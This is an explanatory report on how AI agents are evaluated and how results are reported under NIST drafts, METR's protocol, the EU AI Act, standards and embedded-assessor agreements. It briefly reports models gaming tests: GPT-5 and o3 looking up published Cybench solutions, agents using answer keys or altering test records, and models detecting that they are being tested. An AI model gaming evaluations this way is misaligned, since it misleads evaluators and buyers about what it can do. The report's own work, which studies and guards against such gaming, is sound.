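Cursor, which sells a coding agent, built its own test suite from its engineers' real sessions and also evaluates models in live use. One task in the suite consists of an error report and the word "fix". Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* says that Cursor built the suite after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. Cursor says that its suite matches developers' outcomes better than public benchmarks do.

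This is plausible, since the tasks resemble real work, and it fits the earlier finding that maintainers would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. But Cursor built the suite it praises, and Anthropic's article promotes a model it sells. The tasks also come from Cursor's own engineers, who may use the agent differently from its customers.

Most of this evidence is likely to underreport failures. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and limited their main analysis to agents that had reached at least a pilot. The analysis therefore leaves out teams that abandoned an agent because it failed, although they might have the most to say about misleading tests. The companies in the Singapore programme volunteered, and both they and their testers benefit from a favourable case study. Companies also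 have little reason to publish failures that customers never noticed.

Neither Pan and colleagues nor the Singapore pilot compared agents' scores before release with outcomes afterwards. A company could make this comparison by scoring several versions of an agent, giving each to a random group of users, and checking whether the versions with higher scores also resolve more requests and make fewer serious errors. It would have to include some low-scoring versions, because it would learn little about whether the test works from versions with similar scores. Companies that run A/B tests already collect much of the necessary data, and could publish the results beside each version's pre-release scores.

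## Technical guidance on how to report an evaluation

If a company reports only that "our agent completes 84% of refund requests", the score could come from one lucky run of 50 easy tasks or five runs of 200 typical ones. To interpret it, readers also need to know which version of the agent the evaluator tested, where the tasks came from, how many runs there were, how often the grader makes mistakes, which runs the evaluator left out, and what claim the score is meant to support.

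Most of the technical advice on reporting an evaluation comes from three voluntary documents: a draft from NIST, a guide by an international network of government institutes, and an older protocol from METR.

### NIST AI 800-2

In January 2026, CAISI, the NIST centre that built the transcript-review system described earlier, released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is intended for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. NIST took comments until 31 March but had not published a final version by early December.

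The draft follows an evaluation from objective to report in three stages:

- **Objective and benchmark.** Evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They then document what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it does so directly or only as a proxy.
- **Running the test.** Evaluators design the procedure so that results are comparable between models, resemble real use and stay affordable. They record the settings, track the results and look for bugs.
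- **Analysis and report.** Evaluators give standard errors or confidence intervals, consider publishing results for each task as well as the average, and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

The draft covers agents as well as plain language models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers internet access a particularly consequential choice, because an agent with access may look up the answers. It also reports that CAISI recommends automated benchmarks for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less so for subjective or changing tasks or for work alongside people. A refund agent's work includes both kinds of task. Code can verify the refund in the database, but whether the agent explained a refusal clearly is a matter of judgement.

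### Objections to the draft

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers who developed the reliability metrics, objects that the draft is mainly about capability. It points out that NIST's own risk framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI and defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval". An average score from single runs cannot show that an agent meets this definition.

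The draft treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group wants basic requirements to include repeated runs, reworded instructions, injected faults and questions about the agent's confidence. Reports would then give separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and include the worst outcomes. They would also state whether a person checks the agent's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone.

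An evaluator needs repeated runs to support a claim that an agent is reliable. If the evaluator reports only average accuracy, it may be better to spend the budget on more tasks, as in the earlier example with 500 runs.

The Princeton comment also warns that faulty benchmarks can distort reliability scores more than accuracy. But on Princeton's own leaderboards for the airline tasks, described earlier, removing the faulty tasks changed accuracy, on average, at least as much as it changed predictability or consistency.

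A coalition of 18 civil society groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, objected that an evaluator could follow NIST's draft guidance carefully and still miss discrimination. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a test of language models that recommended homes to buyers. The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing and lending to test whether a system treats people differently because of race or another protected characteristic, and whether its results harm one group more than another.

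McNemar's test can help show whether a change to the input affects an agent's results. Suppose an evaluator sends a refund agent the same 400 requests twice and changes only the customers' names. If 30 requests succeed only with the first set of names and 14 only with the second, the test statistic is (30 − 14)²/44, or about 5.8. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the names probably matter. A report that gives only the average over both sets would hide the difference.

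The housing test also revealed two practical problems. Automated scoring missed invented facts and broken prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw data. The evaluation also stops working if a provider withdraws the model that serves as the judge, so NFHA wants evaluators to plan for a replacement, which they can test on runs people have already labelled.

Insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on evaluation results. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asks NIST to address certification and readers of reports who lack technical training.

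NIST said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments, and it has not publicly replied to them. It has since issued other drafts. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers templates for what organisations publish about their AI systems. An August draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November, NIST sought comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI improves people's own performance (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

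### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in July 2026 as a guide for outside firms that test models with existing benchmarks. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. CAISI hosted the network's meeting in December 2025, and NIST (2026) describes the preliminary consensus there as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts.

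The guide's most specific advice is to keep complete logs of both the tested model and the LLM judge, and to record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and the settings. The serving company matters because two providers can run the same model with different numerical precision or limits on text length, and one version may perform worse. Evaluators should also check LLM judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, and report any sign that the model detected it was being tested.

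Another recommendation is to tune prompts on tasks that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the reported result. For a benchmark of 50 tasks, such as the original τ-bench airline set, only 10 to 15 would be left for the result. At 60% accuracy, the standard error would be 13 to 15 points. Tuning on 15 tasks and reporting on 35 would reduce it to about 8 points. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more.

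The guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them. For agents, the network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol, the Princeton reliability study and the benchmark checklist by Zhu and colleagues. Someone testing an agent therefore has to combine four documents with different purposes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

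### METR's example protocol

METR (2024) designed its protocol to detect whether a model could carry out harmful projects on its own. The evaluator first improves the agent's prompts, tools and training using a public set of development tasks. The agent then attempts a separate, non-public set of test tasks, with a budget for each task of at least twice what a person's labour would cost.

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold, and the confidence interval still includes the threshold, the evaluator either repeats all the tasks until the interval excludes it or treats the model as dangerous. METR notes that this needs a correction for early stopping, because each check of the results is another chance to wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. For a model exactly at the threshold, a single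 check has a 2.5% chance of placing the whole interval below it. If the evaluator checks after each of up to five equal rounds of testing, the chance rises to about 7%.

METR also asks that a person read every run that scored below full marks, to check for faults in the task, the scoring or the scaffold. This check can only raise the score, so a buyer should ask for the same review of successful runs. METR warns elsewhere that dismissing real failures as technical faults makes a model look more capable than it is.

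To combine the results, the protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by the time a person needs. Level 0 starts at one minute, and each further level starts at four times the length of the one before. The evaluator adds up the average success rates of the levels to get a total, L, and converts it into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60.

METR's later time horizons come from the fitted curve described earlier instead. Two of the protocol's hypothetical agents illustrate the weakness of a single figure:

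| Task length | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 to 16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16 to 64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64 to 256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| **Horizon** | **1.7 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

Agent B has the longer horizon because it sometimes completes very long projects. But a shop whose refund requests each take a person ten minutes to handle should choose Agent A, which fails 6% of tasks of that length, compared with 30% for Agent B.

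### A sample report

The report below is for a fictional refund agent, and every name and number in its middle column is invented.

| Item | Entry (all invented) | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 3.2: model M of 1 October, scaffold 1.8, temperature 0.7 | The score applies to whatever version is on sale now |
| Task source | Random sample of September's requests, in English; 60 of the 200 call for a refusal | The agent will do as well on any request |
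| Simulated customer | Model N; 4% of conversations contain a critical error | Every failure is the agent's fault |
| Tasks and runs | 200 tasks, five runs each | The score rests on 1,000 different requests |
| pass@1 | 84.0% (95% interval for similar new tasks: 80 to 88%) | A rival that scores 86% must be better |
| pass^5 | 70.0% | The agent can handle 84% of requests every time |
| Violations | Wrong refunds: on 0 of 200 tasks (upper bound 1.5%). Skipped identity checks: on 3 of 200 (upper bound 3.8%) | The agent never breaks a rule, or only ever harmlessly |
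| Grader | Code compares databases and checks for required lookups. Experts re-graded one run per task and reversed 5 of 168 passes and 3 of 32 failures | Every pass was a correct result |
| Runs excluded | 20, because the test database did not start; all repeated | The evaluator counted every run |
| Rule for cheating | Passes that used the answer key or altered test records count as failures (10 runs) | A higher score always means greater ability |
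| Cost | $0.42 per run, or $0.50 per success | Agents with equal scores are equally good value |
| Claim | Version 3.2 completes about 83% of requests like September's on one attempt | The agent is ready to issue refunds unsupervised |

The experts reversed two more passes than failures among the 200 runs they checked, so the claim is 83% rather than 84%, with a wider margin of about ±5 points. The exclusions and the cheating rule also make little difference. Counting the 20 excluded runs as failures would give 82.4%, and counting the ten cheating runs as passes would give 85.0%. Readers can tell that these choices mattered little only because the report includes the numbers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the cheating rule changed the estimated time horizon more than twentyfold, as described earlier.

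Comparing pass^5 with pass@1 shows whether failures are spread evenly across requests or concentrated on some of them. If every request were equally hard, an agent with a pass@1 of 84% would have a pass^5 of 42%. The reported 70% means that failures are concentrated on certain requests. If the company can recognise those requests in advance, it can send them to staff.

The violations row is the strongest argument against unsupervised use. The test found no wrong refunds, but a shop with 10,000 requests a month could still see as many as 150. Building a limit into the refund tool, as described earlier, would be cheaper than running the thousands of extra tasks needed to lower this bound substantially.

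No single document covers every item in the table. The network asks for the system details, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the judge's agreement with people. The NIST draft adds the qualified claim and suggests reporting results for each task. The Princeton comment makes the case for reporting consistency scores and the frequency and severity of violations. CAISI encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed transcripts and to standardise what each benchmark allows an agent to do.

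An evaluator could still produce a misleading report by choosing the exclusions and the cheating rule after seeing the scores. The network's glossary describes preregistration, a remedy from other sciences in which the evaluator writes down the experiments and drafts the report, then has both reviewed and approved before testing begins. For the refund agent, this would mean setting every row's method in advance and leaving only the results blank.

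### Publishing the tasks or keeping them secret

The sample report describes the tasks but doesn't include them. Publishing them would let outsiders check the answer keys, but agents could then learn the answers in training or look them up during the test. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, NIST caught GPT-5 using published solutions three times and o3 once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough and submitted the secret code it contained.

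In 2026, NIST launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that tests AI models on secret data. Volunteers submit models, and NIST tests them all in an isolated environment with the same metrics and scoring. Organisations can also contribute private datasets, according to Bordoloi (2026). The first tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test agents that act over many steps. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will expand in four phases and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results, because there are few datasets and tasks so far.

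Keeping tasks secret protects a test from contamination but makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Amazon and Princeton researchers could find faults in about half of the τ-bench airline tasks because the tasks were public. If the tasks had been secret, outsiders would have seen only low scores and might have blamed the agents. Secrecy can also fail because, unless the evaluator runs the model on its own computers, the tasks pass through the model provider's servers and the evaluator has to rely on a contract that forbids the provider from keeping them.

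Publishing transcripts creates the same conflict, because a transcript usually includes the task and often a solution. The Princeton comment calls published transcripts a prerequisite for judging safety and compliance, but publishing them all would make the test public. AISI summarises a compromise proposed by Canada's AI safety institute, in which evaluators publish their aims and methods in full and withhold only details that would enable misuse or contaminate the test.

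Outsiders can also inspect secret tasks under an agreement. CAISI has agreements with organisations including METR, RAND and Scale AI that cover access to private benchmarks, according to NIST (2026). Auditors don't need to check every task. If independent experts check 50 randomly chosen tasks out of 200 and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that at most ten of the 200 are faulty, provided they miss no faults in the tasks they check.

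The evaluator can then publish those 50 tasks with their transcripts and keep the other 150 secret. Because the split is random, the two sets should be about equally hard. If a later agent scores 85% on the public tasks and 70% on the secret ones, the 15-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce, and the agent has probably seen the public tasks.

A company that buys a refund agent has reason to keep its test requests private because they contain customers' personal data. It can give the vendor a few anonymised examples to show the format and keep the rest for its own tests of each new version.

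## Laws, standards and outside assessors

The reporting guidance from NIST, the international network and METR is voluntary. A company may also face a legal requirement to run tests, a customer's request for a certificate, or a review by an outside assessor. These differ in whether they are mandatory, which measurements they require, whether they set a pass mark, and who checks the results.

### Testing duties in the EU AI Act

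The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its main testing duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that serves as a safety component in these products can also be high-risk. These duties cover an agent that decides which job applicants a recruiter sees, but probably not the airline agent in the earlier examples, because ordinary customer service is on neither list.

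Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells or uses it under its own name. The law calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and providers must run them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Some risk may remain after the provider has taken precautions, as long as it is "judged to be acceptable".

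Article 9 doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". The provider of a hiring agent might decide before testing that the agent may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. But "at least 90% correct", without a confidence level, arguably fits the wording too. A provider could meet that threshold by testing 20 cases and getting 18 right, and an agent that is right only 75% of the time would get at least 18 right about one time in eleven.

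According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the article gives no figure. Under the accompanying explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider chooses the metric, so a company whose agent has a pass@1 of 84% and a pass^5 of 70% could declare only the first. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also identify legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity rules.

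The provider must keep technical documentation as well. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes:

- the version of the system and how it relates to earlier versions
- the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people
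- the reasons why the metrics suit the system
- the plan for monitoring the system after its release

Annex IV covers much of the sample report in the previous section, but it doesn't explicitly require the number of runs per task, a confidence interval, the grader's error rate or the runs that the evaluator left out. A provider could omit all of these and still have an entry under every heading, though a careful one would include them when describing its procedures.

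Checklists can hide the difference between a documented test and a good one. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the law into yes-or-no items, such as whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record. A "yes" establishes that a document exists, but somebody still has to read it to find out whether the test was any good.

### Later dates and a grace period

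The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The regulation cites late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons.

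Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the provider had sold a unit of the same type and model by that date, so the provider can keep selling an unchanged design to new customers. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030.

This rule suits a machine with a fixed design better than an agent. Suppose a company launches its hiring agent in November 2027 and replaces the underlying language model the following spring. If the new model counts as a significant design change, the agent must meet all the requirements, including the testing duties. If it doesn't, the company may sell an agent that behaves differently from the one it launched, without ever testing it against a threshold under Article 9. The exemption also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements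 that would count as a significant change.

### The missing accuracy standard

EU laws often state a general requirement and leave the technical details to standards bodies. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Using the standard is voluntary. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the areas for which the Commission has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies.

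CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first finished standard, which covers quality management systems, meaning an organisation's procedures for developing, checking and maintaining its products. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission cited it. A provider can therefore have a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but the standard does not cover its agent's accuracy.

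CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) has a chapter on testing, with separate parts on the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and reports. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to a note to one of its definitions, a test report "may contain statistical analysis", so a report without any also fits the definition.

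The accuracy standard is further behind. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project start date of 4 August 2026 for both Part 4 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. That is two days after the accuracy duty was originally due to apply. The committee has been rearranging the series, so it may already have had text for both parts. The committee has less than 16 months from that date until the duties begin for hiring agents. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as containing terms, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A document this general is unlikely to set one accuracy figure for both hiring agents and medical devices.

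To save time, CEN and CENELEC can now skip the final vote on a draft standard if national members approve it in the public enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. If a statistician comments that a test needs confidence intervals, for example, providers may use the first version without them for some time. The process has also been criticised for its secrecy, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission in November for more openness about how the standards are made.

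### Who checks a provider's tests?

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, which the European Commission's *Article 43* page calls "internal control". Biometric systems need assessment by a notified body if the provider has not fully applied the relevant standards or if none exist. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law. A hiring agent needs only internal control, so the company that built it chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and signs the report.

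The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III. It must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. The 2026 regulation lists types of technology that a notified body can apply to assess, and puts "Agentic AI" in a residual category of emerging technologies.

Public authorities can check a system after its release. National authorities supervise most systems, but the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system when its provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority would usually supervise a start-up that builds a hiring agent on another company's model. Under the new regulation from the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, require the company to keep data, and appoint independent experts.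 It can also fine companies, and it must publish its decisions on non-compliance.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider that expects to update its agent's model every few months needs to decide early which updates would require new tests. The regression tests described earlier would supply much of the evidence.

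### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that adopts it must set objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks, decide what to measure, and audit itself regularly. Independent bodies check whether companies meet these requirements and certify those that do. The standard is voluntary, although a customer can require certification in a contract.

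The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the performance of its agents. Suppose two certified companies test their refund agents every month, record the results and have written plans for improvement. Both can keep their certificates even if one agent handles 95% of requests correctly and the other 60%. A buyer learns from the certificate that somebody is responsible for the agent and that there should be records, which the buyer can ask to see.

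ISO and its partner organisations also publish the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing in general. The European draft on risk management takes its definitions of "test plan" and "test completion report" from this series, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 applies the series to AI systems. These documents help an organisation plan and record its tests, but the organisation must decide for itself how often an agent has to succeed.

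### Voluntary frameworks and bank supervision

In early 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. Identity matters when an agent acts for somebody. For example, a bank that receives a payment instruction from an agent needs to know who authorised it. The initiative is a programme for developing standards, so a company can't pass or fail it.

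Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also from early 2026, is closer to the tests in the earlier sections. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, make particular people accountable for it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The tests should cover whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and calls tools correctly, and organisations should repeat them because agents' behaviour varies. The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. Some of its advice is difficult to carry out. In the Singapore testing programme described earlier, most participants struggled to find suitable test data.

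Banks have been checking models for much longer. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models banks use for calculations such as pricing loans and estimating losses. The regulators asked banks to examine whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what later happened. The central idea of the guidance was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed.

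The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition much better than an agent that answers customers and moves money. A bank should therefore check whether the supervisors' model rules now in force include generative AI before assuming that they cover its agents. The principle of effective challenge is useful either way. A bank could apply it by giving a separate team the agent, the test data and the authority to delay a release.

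| Instrument | Binding? | Measurements | Pass mark for the agent | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, declared accuracy | Set by the provider | Often the provider, with authorities able to check later |
| EN 18286 | No, but gives a presumption of conformity | Quality management | None | Depends on the type of system |
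| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through a contract | The organisation decides | None | Certification body |
| Singapore's framework | No | Task completion, policy compliance, tool use | None | The organisation |
| 2011 US bank guidance | Not a law, but examiners used it | Soundness, monitoring, comparison with outcomes | Set by the bank | Independent staff, then examiners |

### Using test results as legal evidence

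Take a hiring agent that reads applications and decides which ones a recruiter sees. Its provider has three results from the methods in the earlier sections, and each could support part of a case under the AI Act:

| Result | Provision | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| pass^k | Article 9, consistent performance | The tested version repeats its correct decisions |
| Upper bound on violations | Article 9, probabilistic thresholds | A particular error is rarer than a limit set in advance |
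| Error rate of the LLM judge | Annex IV, metrics and their suitability | The declared accuracy takes the judge's mistakes into account |

Suppose the provider decides before testing that pass^4 must be at least 70%, with 95% confidence. It runs 300 test applications eight times each and estimates a pass^4 of 76%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The lower confidence limit is 76 − 1.645 × 2.3, or about 72%, so the agent clears the threshold. The provider must also fix k in advance. Pass^2 is never lower than pass^4, so a provider that chose k after seeing the results could pick one that clears 70%.

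The result doesn't show that the agent will perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, as Article 15 requires. All the runs used one version of the agent, so the provider also needs to repeat the tests after updates and monitor the agent in use. An agent can also be consistently unfair. If it rejects everyone with a career gap, and the answer key contains the same prejudice, repeated runs will only make it look more reliable.

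For the violation bound, suppose the agent must not reject people for lacking a qualification that the job advertisement doesn't mention. The provider wants to show with 95% confidence that this happens in at most 1% of cases. As described earlier, this takes 299 independent cases without a violation. A provider can also plan a larger test that tolerates a few violations:

| Violations allowed | Independent cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
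|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing each of the three tests. A better agent is more likely to pass a larger test than a smaller one, but the provider has to choose the test beforehand. If it extends a 299-case test to 473 cases after finding one violation, the 1% agent's chance of passing rises above 5%.

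Deciding whether the risk is acceptable is harder than putting a bound on it. If the agent handles 50,000 applications a year, a 1% rate of improper rejection means 500 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on factors such as how easily applicants can get a human review and how many errors recruiters made before using the agent. Statistics can't settle this, and Article 9 leaves the judgement largely to the provider.

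An upper bound on the violation rate for all applicants can also mask a higher rate in one group. If only 30 of the 299 applicants have a disability, finding no violations is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 9.5% in that group. Annex IV calls for accuracy figures for specific groups, so the provider would need to add test cases for each relevant group.

The judge's error rate raises a similar problem. Suppose an LLM judge checks whether the agent's summaries of applications are correct, and 90% of them are, for native and non-native speakers alike. The judge fails 80% of bad summaries in both groups. But it passes 95% of the good summaries for native speakers and only 85% for non-native speakers, perhaps because it mistakes unusual phrasing for errors. The measured accuracy is then

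0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5% for native speakers, and

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 78.5% for non-native speakers.

The documentation would show a nine-point gap that comes entirely from the judge's errors. Errors in the other direction could just as easily hide a real gap. As with judges that err differently on different agents, the remedy is to have people label a sample from each group.

Dated and signed test reports help with all three results. An authority that receives a test plan dated March and results dated May can check whether the provider kept to the planned metric, threshold and number of cases. If the plan and the results have the same date, the authority must take the provider's word that it set the threshold before running the tests.

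### How independent are outside assessors?

Readers have more reason to trust a test by someone who doesn't profit from a good result. But an outside assessor usually depends on the company for access, and often for permission to publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described new agreements that address these problems.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that supervisors station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

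| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR, so METR's terms are not typical.

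The right to publish matters because a company with a veto could choose which of its assessors' reports to release. Suppose half of all systems have a serious fault, an assessor finds it in 80% of the faulty ones, and sound systems always get a clean report. With one assessor whose report is always published, a clean report lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 17%. If the company instead hires four assessors, who find or miss the fault independently, and publishes only a favourable report, a faulty system has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting at least one clean report. For a reader who sees a clean report and doesn't know about the others, the probability of a fault is then 37%.

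Redaction is a weaker power than a veto, but it can still change what readers conclude. "The agent broke the rule in 12 runs" means little if the company has removed the total number of runs. Some redactions are legitimate, such as removing a passage that would help somebody attack the system or reveal a customer's data. A good agreement would let the assessor say that text was redacted and whether the remaining text still supports the conclusions. A delay can matter as much, because buyers can't use a report on a version of the agent that has already been replaced.

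The scope of an assessment limits what the assessor can find. An assessor permitted to study one monitoring system may study it thoroughly but never see the tests that the company used to decide on a release. Broad access also carries a risk, because assessors who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Rotating the assessors, or having a second organisation review the findings, would reduce this risk.

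Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is accurate about access but not about authority. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't revoke their access, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. The AI Office has legal power to order access and appoint experts, so it is harder for a company to refuse. But this power applies to breaches of the AI Act, while an assessor under contract can also study risks that no law covers yet.

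These agreements mainly concern the safety of the most capable models, and they don't certify that a customer-service or hiring agent works. A company buying an agent can ask the same questions about any outside report a vendor presents: who chose and paid the assessor, what the assessor could see, whether the vendor could stop or edit the report, and whether there were other reports.

### Should the law set a pass mark?

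None of the instruments above sets a minimum success rate for agents. Legislators could set one, for example by requiring hiring agents to make the correct decision in at least 90% of cases.

A fixed threshold would stop providers from choosing a lenient one. Today, two companies that sell hiring agents in the EU can set limits of 1% and 5% for the same error, and both can call their limits appropriate. With a common threshold, an authority wouldn't have to debate what "appropriate" means with every provider. Buyers without statistical training would know that an agent on the market had met a minimum, and careful companies wouldn't lose customers to competitors with lower standards.

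The main objection is that a success rate means little without a fixed set of tasks. The agent in the earlier example of drift scored 91.5% when 10% of the requests were unusual and 81% when 40% were, so whether it passed a 90% threshold would depend on the mix of requests. A law that fixed the threshold but let providers choose the cases would encourage them to choose easy ones.

If the law also specified the test cases, the legislator would have to choose between a public test and a secret one, with the drawbacks described earlier. Any faults in the test would also become part of the law. With a legal minimum of 80%, the unrepaired τ-bench airline test would have kept agents off the market for following the airline's policy correctly. A benchmark's maintainers can correct such an error in weeks, but amending a law may take years.

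Chance can also decide the result when an agent's true accuracy is close to the pass mark. On a test with 200 independent cases and a pass mark of 90%, an agent with a true accuracy of 91% would fail about one time in four, and one with a true accuracy of 89% would pass more than one time in three. Requiring the lower confidence limit for accuracy to reach 90% would prevent most undeserved passes, but many agents that deserve to pass would then need a much larger test to do so.

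No single legal threshold for accuracy suits every use, since an agent that rejects job applicants on its own needs a lower error rate than one whose work staff check. A legislator could weigh the cost of each improvement against the harm it prevents, but some harms, such as discrimination against an applicant, are hard to price. Accuracy also improves quickly, so a threshold based on the agents of 2024 would now be easy to meet and might lead buyers to think the legal minimum was good enough.

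The case for a fixed threshold is strongest where the error is easy to define, the harm is similar for everyone, and a public body can maintain the test. For example, refunding more than a customer paid is easy to define as an error, and code can detect it. The case is weak for open-ended work, where experts disagree about what counts as success.

For other uses, the law could set the procedure and let providers choose the threshold. Before testing, providers would have to publish their threshold, the reasons for it, the source of the test cases and the confidence level. The lower confidence limit of the result would then have to be above the threshold. The AI Act already requires providers to define thresholds in advance, but not to publish them. Deployers receive the declared accuracy, while providers keep the test reports in documentation for the authorities. If thresholds were public,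 a company choosing between two hiring agents could see if one vendor allowed five times as many wrongful rejections as the other.
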